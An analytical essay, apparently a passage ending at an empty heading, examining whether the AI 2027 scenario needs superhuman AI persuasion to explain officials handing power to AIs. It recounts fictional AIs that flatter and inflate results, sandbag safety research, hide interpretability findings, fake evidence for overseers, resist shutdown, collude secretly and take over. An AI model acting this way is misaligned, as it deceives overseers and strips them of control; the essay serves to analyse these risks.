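# How far the AI 2027 scenario relies on AI persuasion to explain human acquiescence

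## The AI 2027 scenario and the people whose consent it needs

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published *AI 2027* online on April 3, 2025. It forecasts how artificial intelligence might develop over a few years, and is written as a story with dates. In the story, a fictional American company's AI systems start as clumsy assistants and become far more capable than any person. There are two endings. In the darker one, an AI that does not share humanity's goals kills nearly everyone in 2030.

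In AI 2027, the AI systems gain power with very little fighting because people give it to them. A committee votes to keep a suspect system running, officials come to depend on its successor for advice, and generals give that successor a place in the military. The AI Futures Project maintains that a typical lobbyist's skill would have been enough to win this much agreement, though a reader might suspect that it requires an AI that can talk anyone into anything. Whether the Project is right depends on who makes each decision and what they know at the time.

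### Who wrote it, and how

Five people wrote AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the project. In August 2021 he wrote a rougher scenario whose correct predictions included sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster with a very strong record. Thomas Larsen did AI safety research and founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the draft to make it more engaging.

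AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the present to mid-2025. The authors then asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again. They say they were not steering toward any particular outcome. About 25 tabletop exercises (war games played around a table) informed the text, and more than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical AI work.

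The authors wrote the dark ending first. They then wrote the hopeful one from the same branching point by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. They recommend neither ending as a plan, but they think the choice that leads to the hopeful one is the better of the two.

The AI Futures Project is less confident about the later parts of its scenario. Through 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 the fictional AIs begin to speed up AI research itself, and progress departs from those trends in ways that nobody has data on. The project concedes that by October 2027 it is guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, which it likens to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The decisions that hand over power all fall in or after that month. A good record at forecasting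 chips and benchmarks therefore offers only weak support for this part of the story, whose plausibility depends on whether the people in it behave as real people would.

The title has also misled many readers about dates. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the authors' modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the single year they thought most likely. Their median, the date by which they gave even odds of AGI having arrived, was later. The two differ when a forecaster thinks AGI may well arrive soon but could also take decades, because the long tail of late dates makes the median later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

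### Some ideas the story takes for granted

Developers make a modern AI by training a neural network, first to predict enormous amounts of text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks, and they reward the results they like. They do not write its goals into it line by line. The fictional company also has a document, the Spec, that sets out the goals and rules its systems should follow. It can train a system on the Spec but has no reliable way to check that the training worked.

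An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. This can happen without any plotting, as when a system flatters users because flattery scored well in training, or makes weak results look stronger than they are. The worse case is a system that knows its goals differ from its developers' and works against the developers while appearing loyal.

Telling these cases apart is hard because an honest system and a carefully deceptive one can behave identically while anyone is watching. Interpretability research tries to get around this by examining the network's internal workings. In the story, the available tools are crude. They can flag that a system seems to be thinking about deception, but they also raise false alarms, so a worried researcher and a relaxed executive can each take the same reading as support for their own view.

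A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its worth depends heavily on who wrote it and whether anyone else can check it, and in the later parts of the scenario the AIs do most of the writing.

Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, including politics and persuasion. Any story about superintelligence therefore includes a superhuman persuader, but the plot may or may not depend on that skill.

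### The story up to October 2027

AI 2027 centers on OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever American firm leads the field, to avoid singling out a real one. DeepCent is its Chinese counterpart. OpenBrain's strategy is to build AI that is good at AI research, so that each system helps produce the next. The strategy starts to work with Agent-1 and works better with Agent-2. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, which strengthens the view in Washington that the United States is in an arms race.

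Agent-3, which arrives in March 2027, writes code better than any human. It is mildly misaligned. It does not scheme, but it tells people what they want to hear and makes its work look better than it is. Over the summer OpenBrain's leaders begin to take its advice on strategy, warily at first and then less so as its short-term advice turns out well. In July the company releases a cheaper version to the public. People find it extremely useful, but only 25% approve of OpenBrain, while 60% disapprove.

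Agent-4 arrives in September. Each copy does AI research better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Together they make roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 does scheme. It carries out most of its assigned work, but it holds back on research that might expose it and plans to build a successor loyal to itself rather than to the Spec.

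Agent-4 does not entirely escape detection. Agent-3, whose job is to test the newer system, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do those tasks badly. Interpretability probes also detect a good deal of thinking about deception and AI takeover, some of it during unrelated work. OpenBrain's safety researchers write a memo, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*.

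The public is furious and Congress issues subpoenas. The White House worries about both the AI and a private company holding so much power, so it sets up the Oversight Committee, in which company leaders and government officials jointly supervise OpenBrain. The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes, and the story splits in two.

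### The two endings

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the race ending first. In it, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, a far more capable system whose only purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Within a few months Agent-5 has wide autonomy inside the company, and most senior officials in Washington listen to its advice. In 2028 it reaches the general public and the armed forces.

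China's leading system, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned. It works out what Agent-5 is doing, since it would do the same given the chance, and the two reach a private understanding. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The humans believe that Consensus-1 will look after both nations, but it serves the two AIs that designed it. In early 2030 Consensus-1 gets permission to build on land where people live, and by the middle of the year it finds the remaining people an obstacle and releases biological weapons.

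The slowdown ending begins with the opposite vote, again 6–4. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question the copies in isolation, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut the system down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is weaker and still misaligned, but it reasons in English that people can read, so it cannot plot for long without somebody noticing. The researchers use Safer-1 as a testbed to work out how to train Safer-2, which has the goals they intended. Safer-3 and the superintelligent Safer-4 follow by April 2028.

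China's leaders do not get this reprieve. They trust DeepCent-2, dismiss American warnings about it, and lose control of their country as a result. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 betrays them in a secret deal with Safer-4, hidden behind another treaty and another Consensus-1. Around 2030, a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years brings down the Communist Party. Humanity survives and grows rich, and a very small group of people controls the AIs. The hopeful branch therefore also includes a government that trusts a misaligned AI, a second case alongside the American one.

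### Who says yes, and when

A plot turn here means a point in the story where people agree to give an AI more trust, freedom or power. Eight of them matter most. The dates come from Kokotajlo and colleagues.

| Date in the story | Ending | Who agrees | What they agree to |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Race | The Oversight Committee, 6–4 | Continued internal use of Agent-4, despite the evidence against it |
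| November 2027 | Race | The Oversight Committee and OpenBrain's leaders | More autonomy for Agent-5 in infrastructure, product development, lobbying and defense work |
| From December 2027 | Race | Cabinet-level officials, powerful members of Congress, military leaders | Daily reliance on Agent-5 as an adviser |
| By mid-2028 | Race | The authorities, then the public | Release of Agent-5 to everyone after a safety case, and a growing acceptance of it |
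| 2028 | Race | American military commanders, with a parallel decision in Beijing about China's own AIs | Deployment of AI throughout the military, with humans out of the loop |
| 2029 | Race | The American and Chinese governments | A treaty that replaces both sides' AIs with Consensus-1 |
| Early 2030 | Race | Governments that the AIs have already captured | Expansion of the robot economy into areas where people live |
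| June 2028 | Slowdown | The Chinese leadership | Continued trust in DeepCent-2, against American warnings |

Some of these decisions are harder to obtain than others. The first takes six votes out of ten, and the people arguing for Agent-4 are human. By 2030, Consensus-1 is asking permission from governments that could not stop it if they refused. Each approval in the race ending also makes the next easier to get, because an AI that already advises the cabinet and runs much of the economy has less persuading left to do. If the plot needs superhuman persuasion at all, it is more likely to need it for the early and middle decisions.

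### Where things stand in December 2026

The first of these turns is still ten months away, and nothing that has happened so far can confirm or refute any of them. People can, however, check the speed of the technology. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's forecasts for 2025 with what happened and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised that figure to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. This is a respectable record, but it doesn't show how a committee would vote.

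The authors' expected dates have moved considerably, both later and earlier. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later, to the end of 2030, and Lifland's to the start of 2035. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a related milestone, the automation of software engineering at an AI company, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest revision came on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most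 bullish of them, had given only even odds of the superhuman researcher before 2029.

Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the speedup is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. The people who wrote the scenario had come to think its dates were too early, but those dates are now close to what they expect again.

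In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) does not accept the forecast, despite having largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer. Tadepalli objects that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. Getting from a superhuman researcher to an AI that outdoes experts in every field may require things that faster research does not supply, such as data from those other fields. METR's report has no evidence on that step. Politics is one of those fields, so if the gap proves wide, a real oversight committee could be voting on an AI that is brilliant at research but only fairly ordinary at politics.

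## What the authors claim about persuasion, and how to test it

The AI Futures Project makes its claim about the typical lobbyist in Appendix O of AI 2027, a short note titled "Superpersuasion". The note goes with the chapter in which Agent-5 starts advising senior officials.

AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could convince any human of anything, because that sort of claim makes readers skeptical. Few people can imagine reading text on a screen and coming away ready to betray their country. The authors' reply is "Well, maybe!", but they aren't sure that even a superintelligence could do this to a typical person, so they keep it out of the story.

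The "maybe" has a footnote about the AI box experiment, a game associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. One person plays an AI locked in a box, and another, who is confident that no AI could talk its way out, plays the guard. To win, the guard only has to keep refusing to let the AI out during their conversation. Some guards have still given in to an ordinary human playing the AI, which the authors find amazing, while others held firm. The game suggests that people overrate their own resistance, but a game between volunteers is very different from a government decision.

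AI 2027 depicts ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, done very well. Most of Agent-5's advantages over a human lobbyist have little to do with talking. It gives better advice than anyone else, gives it faster, and is better at predicting how events will play out. There is also a plausible case for trusting it, which many important people already believed, and Agent-5 can produce arguments and evidence for that case at superhuman speed. Meanwhile, the officials also have to worry about the opposition party, voters, jobs and China.

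AI 2027 says its story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, lobbying, strategy and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist. It adds that Agent-5 is much better at these than the best human, and that the story probably underestimates what such skill could do.

"Make sense" is a modest standard, since a story can make sense without being likely. The claim is also only about Agent-5, so applying it to the committee that keeps Agent-4 running, or to the Chinese leaders who trust DeepCent-2, goes beyond what was claimed.

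### Why the authors think superhuman persuasion is possible

Scott Alexander described the team's thinking in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), but warned that the opinions were his own. The team argued about whether to include superhuman persuasion, since people get worked up about it and it doesn't change the outcome dramatically. In the end they weakly predicted that it is possible.

Alexander starts from the idea that charisma is a normal human skill. Some people learn it from fewer social interactions than others, and an AI that learns faster than any human should be able to do the same. Even if an AI could be no more charismatic than the best humans, it could combine the talents of a charmer, a strategist and a cult leader, which no single person has.

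He then argues that charisma probably doesn't top out at Bill Clinton's level. Clinton is at the far end of a bell curve of charisma, as Usain Bolt is for sprinting, and how far the curve stretches depends on how many people there are. If a law of nature capped running speed at 15 miles per hour, many athletes would be bunched together at that speed and nobody would stand out. Nobody sees such a bunch among charismatic people, so it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of charisma fell exactly where Clinton is.

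This is a decent argument that the limit lies above the best humans, but we can't tell from it how far above. Persuasion also differs from sprinting in that it needs a second person, who has interests and may have good reasons to say no.

Alexander calls the plot "overdetermined", meaning it has more causes than it needs, so removing one leaves the outcome much the same. One example, though he doesn't label it as one, is his explanation of why he expects superintelligences to get government support for automating the economy at great speed. His first reason is that, with China close behind, a long delay would be a kind of national suicide. His second is that politics and persuasion are skills an AI can learn, so AIs that are better than humans at all such skills will generally get what they want. The first reason might well be enough. The second, if true, would explain every approval in the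 scenario, so a reader who accepts it has no need to examine the details of any.

### How much political skill the story gives its AIs

AI 2027 gives its AIs strong political skills. In the scenario, a *New York Times* story about Agent-4 cites tests showing off-the-charts persuasion abilities. In the next chapter, "Superhuman Politicking", Agent-5 is better at internal corporate politics than any group of humans. By December it appears on video calls as a charismatic avatar, and people find it more engaging to talk to than any human. In an appendix on power grabs, the authors also say that superintelligent AI could have much stronger political skills than anyone alive. The danger they describe there is that a person would use those skills to form the right alliances and cut slightly better deals each time.

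The website also has a panel beside the story that scores the leading AI's abilities at each date. One reader reported that Agent-5 scores 4.0 for politics and 3.9 for forecasting in December 2027, which the reader took to mean "wildly superhuman" at both. These scores are consistent with the scenario's table of milestones, in which the AI Futures Project dates superintelligence to the same month. A superintelligence is superhuman at politics by definition, so the politics score restates an assumption and has no separate evidence behind it.

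None of this contradicts Appendix O, in which AI 2027 admits that Agent-5 is far better than it needs to be. But that claim is hard to check, because after November 2027 the race ending never shows anyone dealing with a less talented AI.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) is a later scenario that came out of a research training program, with help from the AI Futures Project. It lists a larger role for AI persuasion and manipulation among its differences from AI 2027. In one scene, American tests suggest that Agent-4 is misaligned, and China's leading AI steers Chinese experts into doubting the results. Even here, the AI succeeds partly because China's leaders already think the United States wants to dominate the world, and its story fits that belief.

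### Other reasons to say yes

Superhuman persuasion means being better at changing minds than the best human persuaders, while unlimited persuasion means being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. Alexander worries that people will hear the first, imagine the second, and dismiss both. The difference matters here because a superhuman persuader can still fail, as it may win over a senator who was leaning its way but not one whose career depends on opposing it.

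People also agree to things for reasons that have little to do with how well anyone argues. Four such reasons recur in the scenario, and the table lists them alongside superhuman persuasion.

| Explanation | Why the person agrees | What would probably change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior trust | They already believed the AI was safe or reliable | A good reason for doubt, such as catching it in a lie |
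| Incentives | Agreeing pays, or refusing costs too much, whoever is asking | Different stakes, such as a rival that slows down |
| Usefulness | They want the AI's work and can't have it without agreeing | An equally good tool from somewhere else |
| Control of evidence | They judge sensibly, but the AI has chosen or faked what they see | An independent look at the facts |
| Superhuman persuasion | The AI makes its case better than any human could | The same case from an ordinary advocate |

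Real decisions usually mix several of these, and two of the distinctions are blurry. One is between persuasion and control of evidence, which Appendix O groups together when it credits Agent-5 with producing "arguments and evidence" at great speed. The two require different defenses, because a committee that fears a persuasive AI can refuse to talk to it and read only the test results, but that doesn't help if the AI wrote the test. They also require different abilities. When Agent-5 fakes a tool for reading an AI's thoughts, the hard part is the engineering, since a human lobbyist could guess that a nervous committee would like to see such a tool.

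The other unclear boundary is between persuasion and prior trust. If officials trust an AI in March because its forecasts were right all winter, persuasion had little to do with it. But they might trust it because it spent the winter charming them, in which case the persuasion happened earlier and is no longer visible when they make the decision. An explanation based on trust is therefore incomplete unless it includes how the AI earned that trust.

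### The substitution test

One way to test the authors' claim is to imagine a plot turn in which the AI has only a typical lobbyist's political skill and everything else stays the same, then ask whether the people involved would still agree. If they would, the turn does not need superhuman persuasion.

Keeping everything else the same is difficult because much of what people admire as political talent is knowing things early and responding quickly. Agent-5 runs as 400,000 copies that share a memory. Even if each copy were no better at politics than a typical lobbyist, together they could talk to every member of Congress at once, remember everything each member has said, redraft a bill before the meeting ends, and forecast votes better than any human. This would not be typical lobbying, even if no single copy said anything a lobbyist wouldn't.

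Strategy raises a similar problem. The authors list it among the skills that could drop to a lobbyist's level, but good strategic advice is part of what makes Agent-5 useful to officials. Lowering its strategic skill in the test therefore reduces the AI's usefulness as well as its persuasiveness.

The workable version of the test is narrow. It lowers the AI's charm, skill in argument, ability to read people and knack for building alliances, but leaves its speed, number of copies, technical ability, forecasts and quality of advice unchanged. This somewhat favors the authors, because speed and foresight also help an AI get its way. If an approval would fail without speed and foresight, the sensible conclusion is that the AI needed superhuman abilities of some kind, even if persuasion was not one of them.

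The answers will also be matters of judgment. The committee and the generals are fictional, and the people who wrote their decisions also made the claim being tested. A reader can therefore only judge whether real people in those jobs, with the same information and pressures, would probably do the same.

Even if a turn in the story clearly passes the test, meaning it doesn't need superhuman persuasion, the skill could still make it more likely. In AI 2027 the same AI has to get one approval after another, so small differences in the chance of each can add up.

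### Five approvals in a row

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI needs five approvals, each independent of the others, and that a typical lobbyist's skill would give it an 80% chance of each. Its chance of getting all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Anyone who looked at only one approval would miss this and conclude that the AI didn't need to be more persuasive than a typical lobbyist.

Now suppose that superhuman persuasion raises each chance to 95%. The chance of getting all five approvals becomes about 77%. The plan, which would probably fail with a lobbyist's skill, would probably succeed with superhuman persuasion, even though no single approval depended on the improvement. A critic could therefore accept the lobbyist claim for each approval and still say that the story as a whole relies on superhuman persuasion.

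How much this matters depends largely on whether the approvals are independent, and in the scenario they plainly aren't. Fear of China favors approval at nearly every step, as does trust in the AI once that trust is established. Because all five approvals share these causes, they tend to be granted or refused together.

Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that the race with China is tense, in which case each approval is 95% likely. If the race is relaxed, each is only 35% likely. Any one approval still has an 80% chance on average, but the AI gets all five about 58% of the time, compared with 33% if the approvals were independent. In the extreme case, where one yes guarantees the rest, the chance of all five is 80%, and superhuman persuasion raises it to 95%, so the gap between the two kinds of AI is 15 points, down from 44 when the approvals were independent.

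Correlation therefore helps AI 2027's argument a good deal, but persuasive skill still matters. Even in the extreme case, that skill cuts the chance of failure from 20% to 5%, which an AI planning a takeover would surely care about.

The arithmetic also treats every refusal as final. An AI that fails to get more autonomy in November can ask again in January with a better record, so the same lobbying skill can achieve more over repeated attempts. One refusal in the story is final, though, because Agent-4 never gets to ask the committee again in the slowdown ending. That is one more reason to examine the early approvals most closely.

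### Marcus and the power of a good story

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims made for AI, did a harsher version of this calculation in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* (2025). He thinks the scenario's force comes from narrative technique rather than forecasting, and compares it to a thriller and to the fiction Michael Crichton wrote to look like science. He also cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Many people who read a short description of a woman named Linda judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Vivid details make a story feel more probable, even though each one adds a condition that must also be true.

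Marcus complains that AI 2027 never assigns probabilities to the steps of its story. He counts its very specific political choices and humans going down without a fight among those steps. As an illustration, he supposes eight independent steps with a 5% chance each, which makes the chance of all eight about four in a hundred billion. He concludes that he is vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

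The calculation is correct but proves very little. Marcus calls the 5% generous without arguing for it, and he assumes for simplicity that the steps are independent. Eight steps at 80% each would come to 17%, so the result depends almost entirely on the probability he chose for each step. The same method would make any detailed account of the future look absurd, including the true one. AI 2027's argument requires only that people be reasonably likely to hand over power by some such path, not that events follow the exact path it describes.

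Marcus's point about technique is stronger, and it applies to the political scenes more than he acknowledges. He objects that AI 2027 switches to politics when it has no technical account to offer, so that the reader learns about Agent-3 from a presidential briefing. But the politics needs support too. In November 2027, China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and most Americans favor talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and "He nods." The scene is good, but it settles a hugely important decision in two words. No AI persuades anyone in it, so it doesn't count against the lobbyist claim, but it does show how easily a skilled writer can make agreement seem natural.

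AI 2027 had partly anticipated the charge. In an appendix on their growing uncertainty, the authors say that much of the project's value would be lost if they just asserted that a smart enough AI would find a way to win. Writing in concrete detail forced them to work out how, and it gives critics something specific to disagree with. They add that they explored many other branches and aren't particularly attached to this one. Alexander answers that the project's research supplements are what turn a "cool story" into a serious contribution to the debate.

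The five supplements to AI 2027 answer part of what Marcus says. They cover computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, AI goals and security, but not whether a committee, a cabinet or a general would say yes. For those decisions, AI 2027 relies on expert feedback and tabletop exercises.

### The tabletop exercises

Many of the exercises are a rough substitution test for persuasion, because a person plays the AI and can't be more persuasive than a human. If the other players hand over power anyway, then human persuasion was enough, at least in that exercise.

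Steven Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), describes playing the AI in a game run by a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. The dozen people at the table included a President, a chief of staff and one man who represented the whole AI safety community. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, during which the AI grew more capable. Dice decided the AI's values, and Adler's roll went badly for humanity. His AI had to choose its own survival over what was right for people if the two conflicted, though it wasn't evil. Adler notes that he is not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be.

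*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes another game based on AI 2027, in which the humans resisted the AI. The game took place in Washington, D.C., and its players included well-known AI thinkers and former officials. After the AI went conspicuously rogue, the players shut AI down internationally and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a very smart AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. At the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost, because the AI would probably find a way to outmaneuver everyone, perhaps by manipulating people, by hacking, or by some means nobody had thought of.

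That ending complicates using the exercises as evidence. The players refused the AI when they had clear proof against it, which supports the view that control of evidence matters a great deal. But they then lost because they agreed that a superintelligence would win. A human was playing the AI, so its superhuman ability came from the players' expectations, and no one had to show how it would win.

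Informal accounts from other players are just as mixed. One thought an AI could take over by persuading people before it was superhuman at persuasion, since everyone important would have an AI adviser by then. But the same player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the games. Another described an American AI that didn't need charm because it could use its usefulness as leverage. It refused to do further research on AI capabilities until people it trusted were in charge of the labs.

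This is weak evidence. Players know the game is about AI takeover, which may make them more suspicious than real officials, or more willing to go along with the AI so that the game can continue. They have an afternoon to decide what a government might debate for months, and no voters will punish them for getting it wrong. The facilitator decides what the AI's efforts achieve, so an AI whose player argues badly may still succeed because everyone agrees that a real AI would have argued well.

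The accounts are also scattered, and together they don't show how often players gave the AI power or why. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) treated a different exercise, Intelligence Rising, more systematically in a journal article that drew on its facilitators' experience. A similar study of the AI 2027 games would be useful, especially if it recorded what the AI's player asked for, who agreed, and whether they were responding to the player's argument or to the facilitator's ruling. Better still, the organizers could run the same game twice, once with an AI that can talk to everyone and once with an AI that can only hand in its work.

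## The committee vote to keep using Agent-4

Agent-4 never addresses the committee that decides its future. In September and October 2027 it continues its research while people argue about whether to trust it, and no scene shows anyone asking for its opinion. If superhuman persuasion influences the decision, the scenario does not show it.

### The warning signs and the memo

The first evidence against Agent-4 comes from Agent-3's noise test and the interpretability probes. Each finding has an innocent explanation. Some prompts give better results for reasons nobody can find, and an AI that does alignment research (work on giving AI systems the goals their developers intend) has to think about deception as part of its job. Only the combination suggests that Agent-4 is working against its developers, and the safety team writes its memo to make that case.

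By then OpenBrain would find Agent-4 very awkward to give up. Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily business. It also runs its cybersecurity, because OpenBrain is terrified of Chinese hackers and no human is as good at hacking as Agent-4. The safety team asks the leadership to suspend Agent-4, bring back Agent-3, and have Agent-3 design a system that people can understand, even if it is weaker. The leaders are interested but don't agree. The evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and they fear that if OpenBrain alone pauses, China will take the lead and gain control over the future.

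The reasons that decide the October vote therefore already exist before the government gets involved. The later debate adds people and pressure, but almost no new evidence.

The leaders' hesitation looks worse because government and OpenBrain officials had agreed in August to have an emergency shutdown system for any datacenter where something suspicious turned up. A month later, Agent-3 finds something very suspicious, and nobody shuts anything down. AI 2027 doesn't mention the system again before the vote, so a reader can't tell whether OpenBrain ever built it. The lapse is believable either way, because the officials would still have had to agree that this was an emergency.

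### The leak and the new committee

The *New York Times* runs the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns." The public already disliked OpenBrain, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to the backlash. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

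The White House creates the Oversight Committee by expanding its existing contract with OpenBrain. The administration considers replacing the CEO with someone it trusts, but gives up after employees protest. It then tells the public that the company used to be out of control and now has the oversight it needed. The announcement gives the administration some credit for acting, although the committee has not yet done anything about Agent-4.

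The company's leaders sit on the committee, so some of the people who judge Agent-4 also profit from it. "AI 2027" doesn't say how many seats each side holds or how each member votes.

### The arguments and the vote

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that Agent-4 may be misaligned, and that the whole project depends on it. They argue that if OpenBrain keeps trusting Agent-4, there is a serious chance that AI will take over. They want OpenBrain to stop all internal use of Agent-4.

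Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is still two months behind. To slow down and stay ahead, the United States would have to sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. Both seem extreme and unlikely.

The CEO pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while OpenBrain carries on at almost full speed. The cleverest persuasion in the scene comes from a human, because this plan lets nervous members vote to continue and feel that they have voted for safety. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

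The case for continuing to use Agent-4 is weaker than it sounds. China had approached American diplomats about arms control in August, without success, and in October it publicly joined the calls for a pause. This doesn't prove that China was sincere, since a country that is losing a race has good reason to ask the leader to stop, but it does make a treaty more plausible than the committee was told.

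Nobody in the October debate mentions that the White House also had a plan that could protect the lead. In August it had prepared to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry, to take computing power from OpenBrain's American competitors. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In the slowdown ending, the President does almost exactly this in November. A committee member who knew about the plan would have had a decent answer to the claim that slowing down meant losing. No AI hides the plan from the committee, so the failure to mention it is an ordinary human omission.

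In the slowdown ending, the same committee, with the same evidence and the same Chinese rival, votes 6–4 the other way. The AI Futures Project attributes this to immense public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment. No AI speaks in either version, and two members changing sides would reverse the result, so the outcome depends on what those two fear and how much.

Even when the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain doesn't shut Agent-4 down at once, and the faction that wants to race remains strong. OpenBrain shuts it down only after researchers catch isolated copies of it in contradictory lies. AI 2027 notes in a footnote that most people would have needed far less evidence than OpenBrain's leaders did. The scenario thus makes these leaders very hard to convince of danger even before any AI tries to influence them.

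The result of a close vote is also easy to change. Suppose ten members decide independently and each is equally likely to vote either way. The chance that at least six vote to keep Agent-4 is about 38%. If each member's chance of voting to keep Agent-4 rises to 60%, the chance of at least six such votes rises to 63%. A good human lobbyist or an alarming intelligence report about DeepCent might have that effect. A superhuman persuader could make the result much safer for Agent-4, though it would need only six votes.

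Agent-4 does affect the vote in another way, by keeping the evidence inconclusive. The slowdown ending reveals that it had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of an AI like itself and had hidden this from the company. If it had shared what it knew, the researchers might have been able to check its goals directly. They could barely follow its research, so hiding the discovery took technical superiority rather than social skill. The substitution test, which cuts the AI's political skill to a typical lobbyist's, therefore changes nothing here, since Agent-4 could still get its six votes even if it were very bad with people.

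### Agent-3's reassuring answers

Agent-3 is the best candidate for AI persuasion in this part of the story. When OpenBrain's staff ask it about the AI race in April 2027, its answers strike them as measured and sober. It acknowledges serious theoretical concerns about whether current methods will work for superintelligence, but adds that "in practice current methods seem to be working well so far." Six months of such answers from a brilliant colleague could make the staff complacent.

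The remark doesn't deserve much weight, because Agent-3 makes it months before Agent-4 exists and is telling the company what the company already thinks. The prevailing attitude at OpenBrain that April is that its alignment techniques "seem to work well enough in practice" and that anyone who disagrees should prove it. Agent-3 tends to agree with whoever is asking, at least on questions where nobody can check the answer, and this kind of flattery strengthens existing opinions more than it changes them. An executive who wants to race will hear that racing is reasonable, but a frightened safety researcher will probably get some sympathy too.

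Agent-3 also does more than any human to get Agent-4 into trouble, since it runs the noise test and reports the result. If its reassurances in April count as influence on the vote, its alarm in September should count too.

Agent-3 may still have affected the vote in a subtler way. OpenBrain's staff could consult it, and it knew more about machine learning than most experts, but it never gave them a frank opinion on questions like this one. An honest Agent-3 might have told them in April that their methods were unlikely to hold up, and with a 6–4 vote, that could have changed the outcome. The failure would then be Agent-3's lack of honesty, since a flattering human consultant could have done the same damage.

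### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

No real committee has had to vote on a system like Agent-4. But in 2026 Anthropic twice had to decide how far to hold back while its competitors continued, and it decided differently each time.

Anthropic's first decision concerned its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released a new version without that commitment. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace,"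 and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

This is very close to what the fictional executives tell the Oversight Committee, except that the competitors are other companies instead of DeepCent. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thinks that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the decision but isn't wrong. He adds that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

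So competition can lead a company that takes these dangers seriously to give up a promise, even without a persuasive AI. But Anthropic's promise was about a future emergency, while the committee has been warned in a memo that the company's best model is already working against it. Ignoring that memo is a bigger step, and Anthropic's February decision is only modest evidence that real people would take it.

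### Anthropic delays a model

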